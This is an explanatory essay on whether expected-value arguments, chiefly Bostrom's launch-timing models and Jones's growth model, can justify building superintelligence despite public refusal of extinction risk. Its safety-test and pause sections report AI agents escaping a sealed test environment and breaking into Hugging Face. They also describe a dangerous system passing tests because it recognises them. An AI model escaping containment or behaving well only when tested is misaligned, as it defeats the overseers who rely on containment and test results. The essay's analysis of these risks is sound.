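# Can an expected-value case for building advanced AI override the public's refusal of the risk?

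## The question and the terms it uses

Several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work. They expect to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, meaning AI with roughly human-level general ability. Supporters hope for cures for most diseases, much longer lives and great wealth. Some of the people building the technology also see a substantial chance that it will kill everyone. The dispute is over whether people who believe both things may go ahead.

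The question reached a wide public in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its builders intend), replied that Coxon was right. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than ten per cent (Los Angeles Times, *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, 2026). This is his own estimate, not Anthropic's (Financial Express, *‘AI could kill all humans’*). He rates the risk from present models as low but fears the superintelligence that might emerge once AI systems take over improving AI systems, and he wrote that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning it.

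The magazine Down To Earth, in *‘We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans’*, gave three reasons why the companies keep building. Developers think the benefits outweigh the risk, they think nobody can learn to make dangerous AI safe without building some, and each thinks a rival will build it anyway. The third reason applies only to a company deciding alone. If a rival would build the same thing a few months later, a company that stops hardly changes the danger to humanity, so it may reasonably carry on even where everyone would be better off if all the companies stopped together. Governments acting jointly can stop the rivals too, and most of the proposals of 2026 concern this joint choice. In July, employees of the leading companies signed a letter urging the US government to coordinate a global slowdown, and Senator Bernie Sanders later introduced a bill to ban the development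 of superintelligence until a federal regulator sets safety rules. According to the Los Angeles Times, opponents answer that people have fixed earlier dangerous technologies as problems came up, and that the United States should not give up control of the most powerful models.

### The terms

The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A ticket with a one-in-ten chance of winning £50 has an expected value of £5, although no ticket pays £5. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, applied the same arithmetic to the release of a single AI model. If the model had a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people, the expected number of deaths from releasing it would be 8,000. Häggström takes that number seriously but does not treat it as decisive,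 because decision theorists have not settled whether to trust an expected value calculated from a tiny probability and an enormous loss. This doubt is much weaker when the probability is ten per cent, which is not too small to reason about.

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. An AI takeover that left people alive but permanently powerless would be such a loss.

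P(doom) is someone's stated probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put his at 10 to 25 per cent in 2023, according to Häggström. P(doom) figures do not always refer to the same event. Hubinger's is for extinction within ten years. Wilkins (2026) reports in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”* that in November 2026 Paul Christiano, a board member of the OpenAI Foundation, spoke of "maybe 20 percent" within a single year, but that he was counting people enslaved or caught in collateral damage as well as the dead.

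A P(doom) is also only a forecast, not a measure of how much risk its holder would tolerate. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed the name "Faust parameter" for the tolerable risk and put his own at two per cent, meaning that he would not consider a lower probability of extinction a good enough reason to halt AI development. Two people who agree that the risk is ten per cent can therefore disagree about whether to stop. Häggström warns about applying such a number to one release at a time. If humanity took a two per cent risk 35 times, it would be slightly more likely to die out than to survive, so anyone who quotes a tolerable risk has to say whether it covers one model or all the development leading to superintelligence.

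The remaining terms concern what people may do to one another, whatever the odds. A constraint is a moral or political requirement that rules an option out, unlike a drawback, which a large enough benefit can outweigh. For example, a surgeon may not take an unwilling healthy patient's organs, even to save five other people. Philosophers dispute whether constraints give way when the stakes are high enough. The constraint at issue with AI would apply to risk imposition, which means exposing other people to a chance of harm, whether or not the harm occurs. Most people would say that a drunk driver who gets home without hitting anyone has still wronged the people he passed.

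Consent here means informed consent, which is agreement by someone who understands the risk and is free to refuse it. Häggström imagines a taxi driver who asks his passengers whether he may jump the gap in a bridge that has begun to open. This would save five minutes but carry a one per cent risk of killing everyone in the car. If the passengers say no, he has to wait.

Legitimacy is the right of a person or body to make a decision that binds or endangers others. An elected parliament may set a speed limit knowing that some pedestrians will die under it, but an association of car makers would have no right to impose the same limit.

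Consent has to come from each person exposed to the risk, whereas legitimacy depends on the standing of whoever decides. A speed limit can be legitimate even though a pedestrian who voted against it never agreed to it. Conversely, a company might guess correctly that everybody would welcome a gamble and still have no right to take it without asking. The difference matters in practice because requiring everyone on Earth to agree would give each person a veto. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström requires only the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, which is closer to requiring a legitimate collective decision than to requiring consent in the medical sense.

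A risk is acceptable to the public if the people exposed to it would endorse taking it when informed. Acceptance is weaker and means only that people put up with the risk. A family beside a busy road may breathe the fumes for decades because moving is expensive, but this doesn't show that they would endorse the pollution if they knew what it did to their lungs and had some say in the matter. Similarly, widespread use of chatbots shows that people accept chatbots, but it is poor evidence that they would endorse a one-in-ten chance of extinction. People also sometimes reject a risk that they would endorse if they were better informed, and a defender of superintelligence may claim that the public is doing so now. That claim is a prediction about what informed people would endorse, so evidence can count for or against it.

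### Expected deaths and daily deaths

One short calculation shows both the appeal of expected value in this dispute and how little a single comparison can carry. A ten per cent chance of killing 8 billion people comes to

0.1 × 8,000,000,000 = 800 million expected deaths.

The 800 million deaths are an expected value. The calculation assumes that AI kills either everyone or no one, so 800 million deaths is not one of the possible outcomes. About 170,000 people already die each day from all causes, or 62 million a year, so 800 million deaths equal about 13 years of deaths at the current rate. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), uses the daily figure in arguing that people alive today could gain life expectancy from building superintelligence even at a high risk.

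If superintelligence would end all these deaths at once, and waiting would make it perfectly safe, then waiting would be worth it only if it took less than about 13 years. By that point, as many people would have died as an immediate launch would kill in expectation.

Both assumptions are very strong. If waiting lowered the risk only from ten per cent to five, it would prevent 400 million expected deaths, and the longest worthwhile wait would shrink from 13 years to six and a half. Deaths from disease and old age also count in favour of building AI only if AI would prevent them. If it prevented one in ten, the original 13-year limit would rise to about 130 years. The benefit might also come slowly. Bostrom expects AI systems just short of AGI to cut death rates gradually, because many new treatments must go through long clinical trials and then take more time to reach patients around the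 world.

Counting deaths also ignores how long people would live. Extinction would kill people of every age, and Bostrom rounds their average remaining life, without superintelligence, to 40 years. If a successful superintelligence gave everyone five more years, each person killed in a failed launch would lose 45 years, and each person who died during the wait would miss out on five. Measured in years of life, the 800 million expected deaths would then equal the losses from about 116 years of waiting. If the gain were 50 years per person, the figure would be about 23. It approaches 13 only when the gain is many centuries, as Bostrom has in mind. The simple comparison of deaths therefore gives roughly the answer of someone who already expects superintelligence to extend life enormously, even though it looks like a neutral count.

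Including future generations changes the comparison far more. A person-affecting view counts only a choice's effects on people who exist now or will exist anyway, which mostly excludes future generations. An impersonal view also counts the lives of people who may or may not come to exist. Häggström cites an older estimate of Bostrom's, which he describes as conservative, of 10<sup>16</sup> potential future humans on this planet. Ten per cent of that is 10<sup>15</sup> lives, as many as would be lost in about 16 million years at the present death rate. No plausible delay would lose nearly as many. Anyone who uses the 13-year figure to argue for haste or patience has therefore already taken a position on the matters in dispute, which are what superintelligence would do for health and whose lives count.

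### Three questions in one dispute

People who disagree about the ten per cent are often answering different questions. The first is whether the expected-value calculation favours building advanced AI, given particular probabilities and values. The second is whether a favourable result permits anyone to impose the risk on people who have not agreed to it. The third is who may decide, which would need an answer even if everyone agreed on the first two.

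A person can consistently hold that the expected-value calculation favours building advanced AI and that building it is nonetheless wrong. For example, a competent adult may refuse an operation that would on average lengthen her life, and a surgeon who operates anyway wrongs her even if she recovers. Similarly, someone might accept every number in Bostrom's paper and deny that a company may act on them. Bostrom does not claim otherwise, and writes that his analysis does not by itself imply any particular policy.

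Utilitarians, who judge actions by the total wellbeing they produce, disagree about whether to build advanced AI. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a polemic against utilitarianism, comes close to treating them as a single camp in favour of building, with everybody else asking for consent. It warns that utilitarians at AI companies might accept a risk of human extinction for the sake of a vastly greater sum of wellbeing, much of it enjoyed by conscious AIs. Some might, but many utilitarians think that delay would produce more expected wellbeing. *The standard case for delaying AI*, a post on a forum of the effective altruism movement (whose members try to do as much good as they can with limited resources), sets out their reasoning before attacking it. Their reasoning is that an existential catastrophe would destroy nearly all future value, whereas delay would only postpone the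 benefits a little. Even a small cut in the risk is therefore worth more than speed, and delay gives researchers time to achieve one. Bostrom made an early version of this argument in 2003, when he showed that very long delays can be best on the impersonal view if they lower existential risk.

The post's author objects that AIs might outlive the humans they replaced and build a flourishing civilisation of their own, in which case human extinction would not destroy nearly all future value. On that view, people who favour delay are motivated by a preference for the human species rather than an impartial concern for wellbeing. One commenter replied that this assumes, without evidence, that an AI civilisation would be worth about as much as a human one. The reply seems fair, although the post's author answers that nobody has shown it would be worth less either. Utilitarians therefore disagree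 largely about what would come after humanity, and a poll of the public provides little evidence about that.

At a ten per cent risk, the utilitarian who wants delay and the person who insists on consent will probably support the same policy. If the risk fell far enough, the expected value of building advanced AI would become positive and the utilitarian would stop objecting, but the person who insists on consent would still want somebody to ask the public.

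The question of who may decide does not depend on the ten per cent figure. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks that forecasts of AI catastrophe are guesses and that the lower ones are probably nearer the truth. But in an interview for the Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026), she objected that the people who carry most of the risk do not make the decisions. Coxon, who takes the danger far more seriously, made much the same complaint. He wrote that the gamble "should not be launched from a private company's Slack" (quoted in International Business Times, *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*).

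Even someone who cares only about expected value has reason to ask who is deciding. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) found that a risk of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to take a greater risk. If that is right, a selfish developer could calculate correctly and still choose a risk that is too high for everyone else.

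## The case for proceeding: the life expectancy of people alive today

The fullest expected-value argument for building superintelligence, from a working paper by Bostrom, is based only on how long people alive today can expect to live. On his simplest assumptions, launching superintelligence with a 97 per cent chance of killing everyone would be about as good a bet as never launching it. This result follows in a few steps from premises that many people would grant, even though it sounds absurd.

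### Surgery or Russian roulette

Bostrom begins with the fact that everyone alive today will die, most of them within a few decades, unless medicine improves radically. He argues that superintelligence could bring about that improvement by curing diseases and restoring old bodies to youthful health. It might also reduce other dangers, such as war and engineered pandemics. If he is right, avoiding superintelligence would not make people alive today safe, because they would all still die, a little later than if AI killed them.

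Bostrom thinks humanity resembles a patient with advanced heart disease who is considering a risky operation. He rejects the comparison of AI development to Russian roulette, which some opponents, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, have made, because a healthy person can put the revolver down and go on living. Without the operation, the patient can expect to live several more months, with a small risk of dying each day. The operation might kill him at once, but if it works he gains many years. Whether and when he should have it depends on how much risk he can stand, how much he cares about the distant future, how much better he would feel afterwards and whether a more skilful surgeon will soon be available. Bostrom's models include a counterpart to each of these considerations.

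The analogy supports a claim about what would be good for people, but doesn't settle who may choose it for them. Bostrom's confidence in the claim also varies slightly between versions of his text. On his website, he calls it "clear" that people's life expectancy is higher if superintelligence arrives reasonably soon, while in the version he posted on a discussion forum, he calls it "plausible".

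### Launching now or never

The simplest model compares launching superintelligence today with never launching it. Bostrom admits that increasingly capable systems may spread gradually, with no single moment of launch, but assuming a single date makes the reasoning easier to follow.

The average person alive today has about 40 years left without superintelligence. Bostrom supposes that with it, everyone would permanently have the death rate of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country. That rate is between 0.05 and 0.08 per cent a year, mostly from accidents and other external causes. At 0.07 per cent a year, people would live for about 1,400 years on average. Bostrom considers this figure conservative because superintelligence could also prevent many accidents and infections.

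Let x be the probability that a launch kills everyone immediately. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which means x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97 per cent.

This is the break-even risk, the probability of extinction at which launching and not launching have equal expected value. The general version is

x < 1 − (q<sub>0</sub> × m<sub>1</sub>)/(q<sub>1</sub> × m<sub>0</sub>).

Here m<sub>0</sub> is the yearly death rate without superintelligence and m<sub>1</sub> the rate after a successful launch. A constant death rate of m gives a life expectancy of 1/m, so m<sub>0</sub> is 1/40, or 2.5 per cent, and m<sub>1</sub> is 1/1,400. The symbols q<sub>0</sub> and q<sub>1</sub> are the quality of a year of life before and after superintelligence. If life afterwards were twice as good, the break-even risk would rise from 97.1 to 98.6 per cent.

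The break-even risk is much lower if superintelligence does less for health. Bostrom puts it at 33 per cent if superintelligence adds only 20 years, so that people can expect 60 more years instead of 40. It rises to 67 per cent if those 60 years are twice as good as present ones, and to 93 per cent if they are ten times as good.

Even the lowest of these figures is far above ten per cent. With a ten per cent risk of extinction, launching beats never launching if success would add at least about four and a half years to the average life (0.9 × 44.4 = 40), or fewer if it would also make life better. So someone who shares Hubinger's estimate of the risk doesn't need to believe in 1,400-year lives for the calculation to favour launching.

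These models count only the risk of extinction. Bostrom notes that a misaligned superintelligence might leave many people alive, so the tolerable probability of misalignment could be higher than the tolerable probability of extinction, plausibly 100 per cent on his assumptions. He would also allow x to mean the share of humanity that a launch is expected to kill, which raises a separate moral objection about sacrificing some people for others.

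The comparison is weak because hardly anyone proposes never building superintelligence. Even Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban and think that building it soon would almost certainly kill everyone, seem to Bostrom to favour building it eventually. Most of his opponents want to launch it later, when it is safer, so to answer them he needs a model that includes launch dates.

### Choosing when to launch

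Waiting gives researchers time to lower the risk, but people go on dying in the meantime. Bostrom writes p<sub>0</sub> for the risk of extinction if the launch happened today and r for the rate at which safety research reduces it. If the risk falls each year by 10 per cent of its current level, r is −ln(0.9), or about 0.105. After t years the risk is p<sub>0</sub>e<sup>−rt</sup>, and the expected remaining life of someone alive today is

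E(t) = (1 − e<sup>−m<sub>0</sub>t</sup>)/m<sub>0</sub> + e<sup>−m<sub>0</sub>t</sup> × (1 − p<sub>0</sub>e<sup>−rt</sup>) × 1/m<sub>1</sub>.

The part before the plus sign is the number of years the person can expect to live before the launch. The part after it multiplies the chance of surviving until the launch by the chance that the launch succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow success. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best time to wait:

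t* = (1/r) × ln[p<sub>0</sub>(m<sub>0</sub> + r)/(m<sub>0</sub> − m<sub>1</sub>)].

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch at once.

If the risk today is 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is about eight months. If the risk today is 50 per cent and falls at the same rate, the best wait is 9.4 years. In both cases the launch takes place when the risk has fallen to 18.6 per cent.

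The agreement is no coincidence. Putting t* back into the formula for the risk gives

risk at launch = (m<sub>0</sub> − m<sub>1</sub>)/(m<sub>0</sub> + r),

and p<sub>0</sub> has disappeared. The reason is that a decision to wait one more year depends only on what that year would bring. At a risk of 18.6 per cent, another year of research lowers the chance of extinction by nearly two percentage points. During the same year 2.5 per cent of people die, and about four in five of them would have gone on to enjoy a successful launch, so the wait costs about 2 per cent of people a very long life. Gain and loss balance. A world that started at 50 per cent faces exactly the same choice when it gets there; it has just taken longer to arrive. A world that starts at ten per cent is already past that point and, on these figures, should launch immediately.

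Bostrom calculates the best wait for a wide range of values of p<sub>0</sub> and r, without estimating either. The waits are longest when progress is moderate. From a starting risk of 50 per cent, he finds it best to launch at once if the risk falls by 1 per cent a year, to wait 9.4 years if it falls by 10 per cent, and to wait just under two years if it falls by 90 per cent. When research is very slow, waiting reduces the risk too little to justify the deaths in the meantime, and when it is very fast, a short wait is enough.

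Binder's 2021 model, in which a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, weighs the single risk of launching superintelligence against the background risks that build up every year without it. As Bostrom summarises it, the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement has fallen to the level of the background risk. Bostrom's own rule is nearly identical, except that it uses each person's chance of dying as the background risk instead of the danger to humanity. If humanity ran a background risk of extinction of one in a thousand a year, and AI risk again fell by 10 per cent a year, Binder's rule would put the launch at a risk of just under 1 per cent. Counting ordinary mortality raises that figure to 18.6 per cent.

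### What moves the date

The basic model treats a year of life in the year 3000 as equal to a year of life now. Bostrom relaxes this and other simplifications one at a time. The table gives his results for a risk that falls by 10 per cent a year, and the launch risks that follow from them. Each row keeps the assumptions of the row above unless it replaces them.

| Assumption | Best wait from 20% risk | Best wait from 50% risk | Risk at launch, starting from 50% |
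|---|---|---|---|
| All years of life count equally | 8 months | 9.4 years | 19% |
| Later years count for less (3% a year) | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15% |
| Life after success is twice as good | None | 6.7 years | 25% |
| Each extra year is worth less than the last | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 21% |

Discounting, which means giving later years less weight simply because they are later, favours a longer wait. At 3 per cent a year, it reduces the 1,400 years to the equivalent of about 33 years at full value and the 40 years to about 18. The longer life is then worth less than twice as much as the ordinary one, instead of 35 times as much, and the break-even risk in the now-or-never comparison falls from 97 per cent to about 44 per cent. Bostrom concludes that discounting rarely produces very long delays unless the rate is high, which holds when safety research is quick. But where the risk is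 50 per cent and falls by only 1 per cent a year, a 3 per cent discount rate changes his result from launching at once to waiting 29 years.

A better life after success favours an earlier launch, up to a limit. With the same discounting and a risk that falls by 10 per cent a year, even an infinitely good life would not justify an immediate launch at a risk above about 34 per cent. The better that life would be, the more it matters to live to see a successful launch, and at high risks waiting still improves the chance of doing so. When the difference in quality is large, discounting can also favour launching earlier rather than later, because an impatient person wants the better life sooner.

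The last row allows for risk aversion. Most people would value an extra ten years more if they expected to live to 30 than if they expected to live to 1,390. Bostrom represents this with a curve from health economics on which doubling the total amount of life makes it about 1.7 times as valuable. This adjustment moderately lengthens the waits.

#### A pause once AGI exists

Safety research may not progress at a steady rate. Until AGI exists, researchers have to work on weaker systems and guess which of their methods will carry over. Once it exists, they can study it directly and use its abilities in their research. Bostrom therefore expects a burst of very rapid progress lasting weeks or months, then about a year of fairly fast progress, several slower years and a long period in which little improves. He sums up his conclusion as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In most of his scenarios,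 the best plan includes a pause of a few months or a few years once AGI exists. In many of them, it is also best to reach AGI sooner than would otherwise happen, because that brings the productive period forward.

This plan only works if developers can contain a finished AGI safely while they study it. If the system could escape or do serious harm before anyone deployed it, the dangerous moment would come before the pause began. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in a supposedly sealed environment escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Hurrying to AGI also leaves researchers less time to learn how to contain it.

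#### Safety tests

Decision-makers would not know the true risk, so Bostrom also builds a model in which they learn about it from tests. The new system starts with one of seven levels of risk, from 1 to 99 per cent, all equally likely. Each time research has cut the risk by another fifth, the developers run a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. By the first test, the average risk across the seven possibilities has dropped from 50 per cent to 40. If the system passes, the estimate falls to about 24 per cent; if it fails, the estimate rises to about 64.

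The best plan is then to launch after enough good test results and keep working after bad ones, rather than set a date in advance. Such tests can identify a terrible system but can hardly distinguish a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one. Bostrom says they help only if the people in charge are willing to act on a failed test. He also assumes that dangerous systems fail more often. That assumption would not hold if a dangerous system behaved well because it recognised the test, and the result would be falsely reassuring.

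#### Priority for the worse-off

The best launch date differs from person to person. Somebody who is old or gravely ill may not live to see a later launch, and somebody in misery has less to lose from a failed one. Many philosophers and economists hold that a benefit counts for more when it goes to someone who is badly off, a view known as prioritarianism. Bostrom argues that this view favours an earlier launch than the models above do. He points out that people in poor countries have less time to wait, because their shorter lives more than offset their younger age. He thinks that concern for relatives roughly balances out, since an old woman might want a delay for her grandchildren's sake and a young man might want to hurry for his parents' sake.

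The argument is about people's interests, which may not match what they say they want. It also assumes that the poor and the sick would receive the benefits. Bostrom sets aside the question of which countries and people would gain most, although a prioritarian would want it answered first.

### How a pause can go wrong

The models assume that somebody can set the launch date, but nobody has that much control over it. Bostrom also lists many ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm.

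A pause that came too early might look pointless and leave people unwilling to pause later, when it would help. If people ignored warnings and no disaster followed, they would stop believing those who gave them. A bitter campaign for a pause could drive a few supporters to violence, polarise opinion and lead AI companies to unite against their own safety researchers.

Others concern the rules and who escapes them. Badly written regulation could add paperwork without reducing the danger. Development might continue in secret or move to less careful companies and less cooperative countries. An exemption for national security would push the work towards the military, where there is less openness and a greater risk that somebody uses AI to seize power. Calls for a pause could also alert governments to the strategic value of AI and intensify the race between them. Some countries might cheat on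 a treaty, and accusations of cheating might start a conflict.

Even an effective pause could cause problems. It might cause a recession and make people more inclined to fight over what they have. The world would be exposed for longer to dangers, from existing AI and other sources, that better AI could have reduced. The surveillance needed to enforce the pause might expand beyond its purpose and become totalitarian. Chips and algorithms might keep improving, so that AI would advance suddenly when the pause ended, leaving society no time to adjust. The pause might also become permanent, and then nobody would receive the benefits of advanced AI.

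Bostrom assigns no probabilities to the dangers he lists, so the list cannot show that a pause would do more harm than good. He accepts that calls for a pause might help even if they failed, for instance by increasing funding for safety research. Several of the dangers, such as military involvement and rivalry between states, would also exist without a pause. One critic replies that a pause in 2023 might have come too early but that a pause in 2026 probably would not.

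The list is more useful for comparing kinds of pause. Bostrom is most comfortable with a leading company using its lead over rivals to take extra precautions. Such a pause needs no new authority and ends automatically when a competitor catches up, but he thinks current leads are only a few months. A ban by one government could last longer but carries more of the dangers above. A worldwide ban with effective inspections would reduce the risk of secret military projects but increase the risk that the ban never ends. He sees some room for a limited deal in which the United States and China suspend their largest training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors verify it. That is fairly close to the coordinated slowdown that AI company employees asked for in July 2026.

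Bostrom denies that the analysis implies any particular policy, and at the top of the forum version he advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers. He adds that he had planned a companion analysis from the impersonal point of view but might never write it. Critics expect people to quote the surgery analogy in favour of speed anyway. Anyone who does so has to supply the steps from the analysis to a policy of speed, including a reason to think the available kinds of pause would go badly.

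### Testing the premises

#### The death rate

The worked example above assumes a constant death rate of 2.5 per cent, a simplification that matters a great deal at a ten per cent risk. This rate gives the right average remaining life but puts far too many deaths in the near future. About 62 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.8 per cent, because most people are young or middle-aged and have decades left. About a third as many people would therefore die during a short wait as in Bostrom's model.

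With 0.8 per cent instead of 2.5, the risk at which it is best to launch falls from 18.6 per cent to about 6. If the risk starts at ten per cent, the best plan changes from launching at once to waiting about four years. If it starts at 20 per cent, the best wait grows from eight months to about 11 years. These waits are slightly too long because the people alive today would die at a higher rate as they aged, but the correction is small over a few years.

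The surgery analogy has the same flaw, because the heart patient has months to live while the average person has 40 years. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the death rate that Bostrom hopes superintelligence will give to everyone, so she loses almost nothing by waiting another year.

#### Very long lives

The figure of 1,400 years assumes that ageing ends and that nothing else goes badly wrong for a very long time. If the world after superintelligence carried even a 0.5 per cent yearly risk of a catastrophe that killed everyone, life expectancy would be about 175 years and the break-even risk would drop from 97 per cent to 77 per cent, which is still well above ten per cent.

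The benefits might also reach only some people. If success gave 1,400 years to one person in ten and changed nothing for the rest, the break-even risk would again be about 77 per cent. At a ten per cent risk, average life expectancy would break even if about one person in 300 received the long life. A calculation based on averages can therefore favour building advanced AI even if almost everyone faces a chance of death and gets nothing in return, and those people would be unlikely to accept that argument.

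Bostrom also assumes that after a launch people either live good lives or die. Critics point out that some outcomes could be worse than death. If a small group controlled a superintelligence, or if its goals came out slightly wrong, people might live for centuries in conditions they could not escape. In the model, q<sub>1</sub> could then be negative, but Bostrom allows only positive values. Suppose such a life lasted 1,400 years and each year was ten times as bad as a year of life today is good. If the risk of extinction were 10 per cent, an additional chance of about 8 per cent of such a life would make launching worse than never launching. Nobody knows how likely or how bad such outcomes would be, but leaving them out biases the calculation towards launching.

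#### Medicine without superintelligence

The case for hurrying also depends on medical progress staying slow without superintelligence. In one scenario Bostrom examines, people become confident that the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90 per cent within five years. They could then wait 50 years for AI to become very safe, with a lower risk of dying first than they now face over ten years. Such a breakthrough might come from ordinary research or from AI short of superintelligence. However, he thinks a sudden change in death rates around the arrival of AGI is more likely to be for the worse, since near-AGI systems might help people make biological weapons or start a war. A rise in death rates would be a reason to keep the pause short.

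Critics complain that he never estimates how likely a medical breakthrough is, although he models the progress of AI safety in great detail. The omission hardly affects the choice between launching now and never launching. If there were an even chance that other research would give everyone the same 1,400 years, the break-even risk would fall from 97 per cent to about 49 per cent, still far above ten per cent. But it matters a lot for when to launch, because a good chance of living long enough to see a safer launch removes most of the reason to hurry.

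In reply, Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would make it best to wait longer, and he said the same of cryonics, preserving people at death in the hope of reviving them later. He noted that longevity research had so far moved slowly and that expensive treatments might not reach most of the world. He thought there was a decent chance that existing preservation methods already work, but hardly anyone uses them. He also suggested that AI might speed up medicine before superintelligence arrives, which would be another reason to hold any pause as late as possible. He did not estimate the size of the effect.

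#### What 1,400 years are worth

Bostrom remarks that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying on the spot. His curve for risk aversion also implies refusing the coin flip, but only narrowly. Without discounting, someone whose preferences followed the curve would accept up to a 40 per cent chance of immediate death in exchange for doubling their remaining life. With discounting at 3 per cent, the figure is about 17 per cent, roughly the one-in-six risk of a round of Russian roulette. Some people might accept that risk, but if most would refuse it, the model overstates what long lives are worth to them. The studies behind the curve can't show how people would value centuries of life, since nobody has lived that long.

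Someone might also think that about 70 years makes a full life and that more adds little. On this view the best wait becomes much longer, because the old would gain little and the young would risk losing a normal lifespan. Bostrom replies that people lose interest in extreme old age because of the illness and loneliness that now come with it, and that superintelligence would remove these. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The study shows that old people value the time they have, even in poor health. It is much weaker evidence about whether a healthy person would risk the next 40 years for a chance of another thousand.

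#### Only existing people count

The models give no weight to people who might be born later, so extinction counts as no worse than the deaths of everyone alive at the time. Critics think this assumption determines the result. They add that counting only years of life leaves out even the wishes of existing people, many of whom want their children to have children and humanity to continue.

Bostrom replied that he would defend the person-affecting view only as one component of a fuller moral view, not as correct or as the view he holds all things considered. When critics said he had not made the assumption prominent enough, he pointed to the paper's subtitle, *Mundane Considerations for Existing People*. The paper also states the restriction early on. But his conclusion that surgery is "the appropriate analogy" doesn't repeat it, so a reader could easily take that conclusion as his overall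 verdict.

Bostrom also argued that voters and governments usually give little weight to people not yet conceived. A critic pointed to climate policy and nuclear waste storage, where governments plan decades or centuries ahead. Bostrom answered that governments still act more as if they care about their present citizens than as if they weigh all possible future lives equally, and cited public debt as an example of how they treat later generations. Both can be right, because a government may care much less about future people than about its own voters and still regard the end of humanity as far worse than the deaths of those voters. It could justify ignoring extinction altogether only if it gave future people no weight.

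Even a little concern for the future is enough to change the best launch date substantially. One critic suggested assuming that people would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for later generations. In the example that starts from a 20 per cent risk, using Bostrom's death rate and a risk that falls by 10 per cent a year, that sacrifice would allow a wait of about 11 years instead of eight months, reducing the risk at launch from 18.6 per cent to about 6 per cent.

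## How the answer changes with the value placed on growth and future generations

Bostrom's calculation favours building superintelligence because doing so would add so many years to people's lives. Greater wealth enters only as a multiplier on the quality of those years. Economists have started from wealth instead, and the acceptable risk of extinction in their models ranges from almost zero to more than one in three. Most of the difference comes from a single assumption about how much people benefit from becoming far richer than they already are.

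### What more wealth is worth

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; journal version 2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asked how much extinction risk a society should accept in return for economic growth of 10 per cent a year, five times the long-run American rate. He gave the choice to a social planner, an imagined decision-maker who maximises total welfare.

The planner needs a utility function, which is a rule for turning a person's consumption into a measure of how well off they are. Jones gives death a utility of zero. To place life today on the same scale, he uses the values that American safety policy puts on preventing deaths, which imply that a year of life is worth about $250,000. That is roughly six times the average annual consumption of about $40,000, so Jones sets the utility of an average American year at 6.

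For people richer than that, the gain from further consumption depends on the shape of the curve. With logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds about 0.7, so utility has no upper limit. With a risk-aversion parameter of 2, the formula is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's. Doubling consumption raises utility from 6 to 6.5, doubling it again adds only 0.25, and no amount of wealth can take it above 7. With a parameter of 3, the ceiling is 6.5. In slides for a talk, Jones (2025) explained the ceiling by saying that nobody needs a fourth flat-screen television.

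The parameter measures risk aversion because the same curve describes how a person values gambles. If a fortune would make someone only slightly happier, she will not risk much of what she has to win it.

### How long to run a dangerous machine

In Jones's simplest model, the planner chooses how many years to run an AI. Each year raises consumption by 10 per cent and carries a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone. For simplicity, all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, and the survivors keep their new standard of living for ever. Another year is worth having as long as

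g > δ × v(c),

where g is the growth rate, δ is the yearly risk and v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. The planner should therefore stop when v(c) reaches g/δ, which is 10 in this example. It starts at 6 and rises as people get richer, since they have more to lose and less use for extra money.

With logarithmic utility, v(c) is 6 + ln(c). It reaches 10 only when consumption has grown 55-fold, which takes 40 years. The chance of extinction over those years is 1 − e<sup>−0.01 × 40</sup>, or 33 per cent. With a parameter of 2, v(c) is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 after four and a half years, when consumption has grown by 57 per cent. The chance of extinction over that period is 4 per cent. A parameter of 3 shortens the period to 2.4 years and lowers the chance of extinction to 2 per cent.

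If the yearly risk were 2 per cent instead of 1, g/δ would be 5, below the starting value of 6, and the planner would never switch the AI on, even with logarithmic utility. Jones says he made up both yearly risks, so the 33 per cent illustrates the mechanism and shouldn't be read as an estimate of what society ought to tolerate. The 33 per cent is also the total risk at the best stopping point, which differs from the break-even risk. If the planner had to take the whole 55-fold gain in a single gamble or go without, the break-even risk would be 1 − 6/10, or 40 per cent.

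In the model, the economy does not grow without AI. In one extension, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year once the AI is off. Ordinary growth then provides some of the gains without the risk, so with nearly logarithmic utility, the best running time falls from 37 years to 15 and the total risk falls from 31 per cent to 14 per cent. With a utility parameter of 2, the planner never switches the AI on.

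The same extension models a six-month pause that lowers the yearly risk by 5 or 10 per cent of its level. With growth of 30 per cent a year at stake, the pause usually does slightly more harm than good. It helps only when utility is close to logarithmic and either the planner cares a lot about the future or the pause cuts risk by the larger amount. Further results, on the best length for a pause, were corrected in August 2025 because the original program produced answers that were better than similar ones but not the best overall. In the corrected results, pausing is worthwhile for some combinations of assumptions.

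### One gamble, with and without longer lives

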